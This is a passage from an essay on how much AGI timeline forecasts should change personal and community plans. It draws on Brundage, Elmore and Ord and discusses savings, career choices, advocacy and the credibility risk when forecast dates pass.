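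The expected date of AGI is a poor guide to how much to save without a view of what happens next. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), Brundage wrote that AI might within years make the economy rich enough for people to retire early in comfort, provided that governments shared the gains fairly. He also worried that it would first take opportunities from people who desperately want work. Someone who expects the comfortable retirement needs a smaller pension, while someone with the same timeline who expects to lose her job in 2029 needs more savings. Saving is pointless if everyone dies, but even someone who expects that could use savings in the other outcomes she considers possible.

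### When the date makes little difference

In 2022, Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that the community spent too much effort on timelines. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away rather than a hundred, but he thought that within a more realistic range they should mostly do the same things: assess the risks of AI systems, get competent people into government and companies, start serious regulation, and do basic safety research. In 2020, he and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images by 2022. Being right hadn't helped them prepare very much, because somebody still had to examine each system and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

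He also thought the early work on timelines had already achieved its main purpose of showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. In the old debate that Toner described, whether people thought they should prepare at all depended on when they expected AGI. Once both sides agree that preparation should begin, a disagreement over 2033 or 2040 affects fewer decisions.

Several readers of Brundage's essay objected that plans depend on when AGI arrives, even if goals don't. One, who discussed careers and community-building with others, said "Ugh, as usual, it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week. He would look for promising technical researchers if AGI is near, and put relatively more into building up policy expertise if it is further off. Another pointed out that if a project helps only when AGI comes within ten years, doubling the chance of that justifies spending twice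 as much on it. A technology that takes thirty years to have an effect loses more than half its value for someone whose median estimate for AGI is twenty years away.

Both sides can be right. Whatever the timeline, a government needs people who understand AI, but a 22-year-old still has to decide whether to spend three years at law school before joining it. The allocation model's results are also mixed. Someone who mistakes a 40% chance of early AGI for 50% wastes almost nothing, while someone who mistakes it for 80% wastes a third of the budget. One safety researcher who often writes about timelines similarly thinks that a median of six years rather than fifteen makes little difference, but that moving from a 20% to a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within three years should change what people do. In the model with L at 1, someone who plans for 20% when the right figure is 50%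 wastes the equivalent of a fifth of her resources.

By October 2024 Brundage had changed his mind about the value of forecasting. He still thought many policies were good on almost any timeline, but had concluded that most policymakers won't act unless they think the situation is urgent. Forecasts might persuade them, if the urgency is real and someone can explain it credibly. Persuading policymakers is a better reason to forecast than continually revising one's own plans, but it also tempts forecasters to give early dates, which are more persuasive than late ones.

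In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) took a harder line than Brundage, arguing that people already know enough about the danger to act, and that a plan which changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people treat the median forecast as a deadline, abandoning projects that might peak in 2029 and spending months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. She also thought constant talk of dates frightened newcomers without helping them act.

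Elmore's example of a plan that works on any timeline is her campaign for a pause in AI development. The demand may be equally sensible whether AGI is three or fifteen years away, but the best way to campaign for it depends on the timeline. A critic replied that it matters whether the current American administration will make the key decisions, and whether the people who make them will remember what campaigners said in 2025. If they won't remember, training people may be worth more than publicity now. Elmore answered that timelines were a poor way to persuade politicians or the public, since people panic or quibble over the forecast instead of facing the danger.

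A writer of public articles on short timelines thought her complaint didn't apply to his work, because he was writing for people outside the community, most of whom, he said, hadn't heard the arguments. He agreed that nobody should adjust plans from month to month, and that many people should build skills for the 2030s even if those skills might come too late. But he thought the large change in timelines between 2022 and 2024 should have made many effective altruists reconsider their plans. That seems sensible, since a ten-year change is reason to reconsider a career even though a six-month change usually isn't.

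### If the dates pass

Public forecasts can change events as well as plans. In the discussion of Elmore's post, one person worried that investors who came to believe in short timelines, but didn't worry about the danger, would rush to fund AI companies and bring AGI closer. A researcher who had published influential evidence of fast progress said he had feared this too, but hadn't seen it happen. The venture capitalists he heard from mostly wanted to invest in start-ups that build products on existing models, since few of their firms could afford to invest in the largest AI companies. He acknowledged that the people who contacted him might not be typical.

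The same critic of public forecasts asked whether anyone would keep listening if a bold prediction failed. Even calibrated forecasters will see half of their medians pass without AGI, and if the public hears each median as a deadline, those forecasts will look like failures. Shared timelines make this worse because many forecasts will appear to fail at around the same time. Three quarters of the summit attendees had medians no later than 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2037, critics could say that most of the field's leaders were wrong, even if each of them had given it a substantial chance of taking longer.

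Such a loss of credibility would hurt the community if AGI comes late and there is still work to do, so people who plan only for early AGI are likely to underrate it. Ord lists it among the ways the community could lose influence by 2035, and recommends being less willing to say things that would discredit the community's concerns if AGI took longer. Brundage had considered reputation his weakest argument against timeline work, because he thought effective altruists should be willing to say strange things that are true. A reply to his essay went further and warned that hiding honest views to protect a reputation also damages trust.

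If AGI takes longer than expected, how much the community loses will depend partly on what it has claimed. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expected effective altruists to face some consequences for overestimating how close AGI is, but thought a 10% chance that current methods lead to AGI would be more than enough to justify their work on it. A campaign based on a 10% chance can continue through a decade without AGI more easily than one based on a predicted date.

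A reader of Ord's essay wished that *AI 2027* had a later year in its title, predicting that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will dismiss the forecasters as "tech-bro idiots". Another replied that it can be just as prudent to warn people about something that might happen much sooner than they expect. When the first reader asked how to explain a whole distribution to friends who don't think in probabilities, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. If it hasn't come by the end of 2030, this will still be an accurate account of what the forecasters believed, and the friends will have had no reason to expect it by a fixed date.
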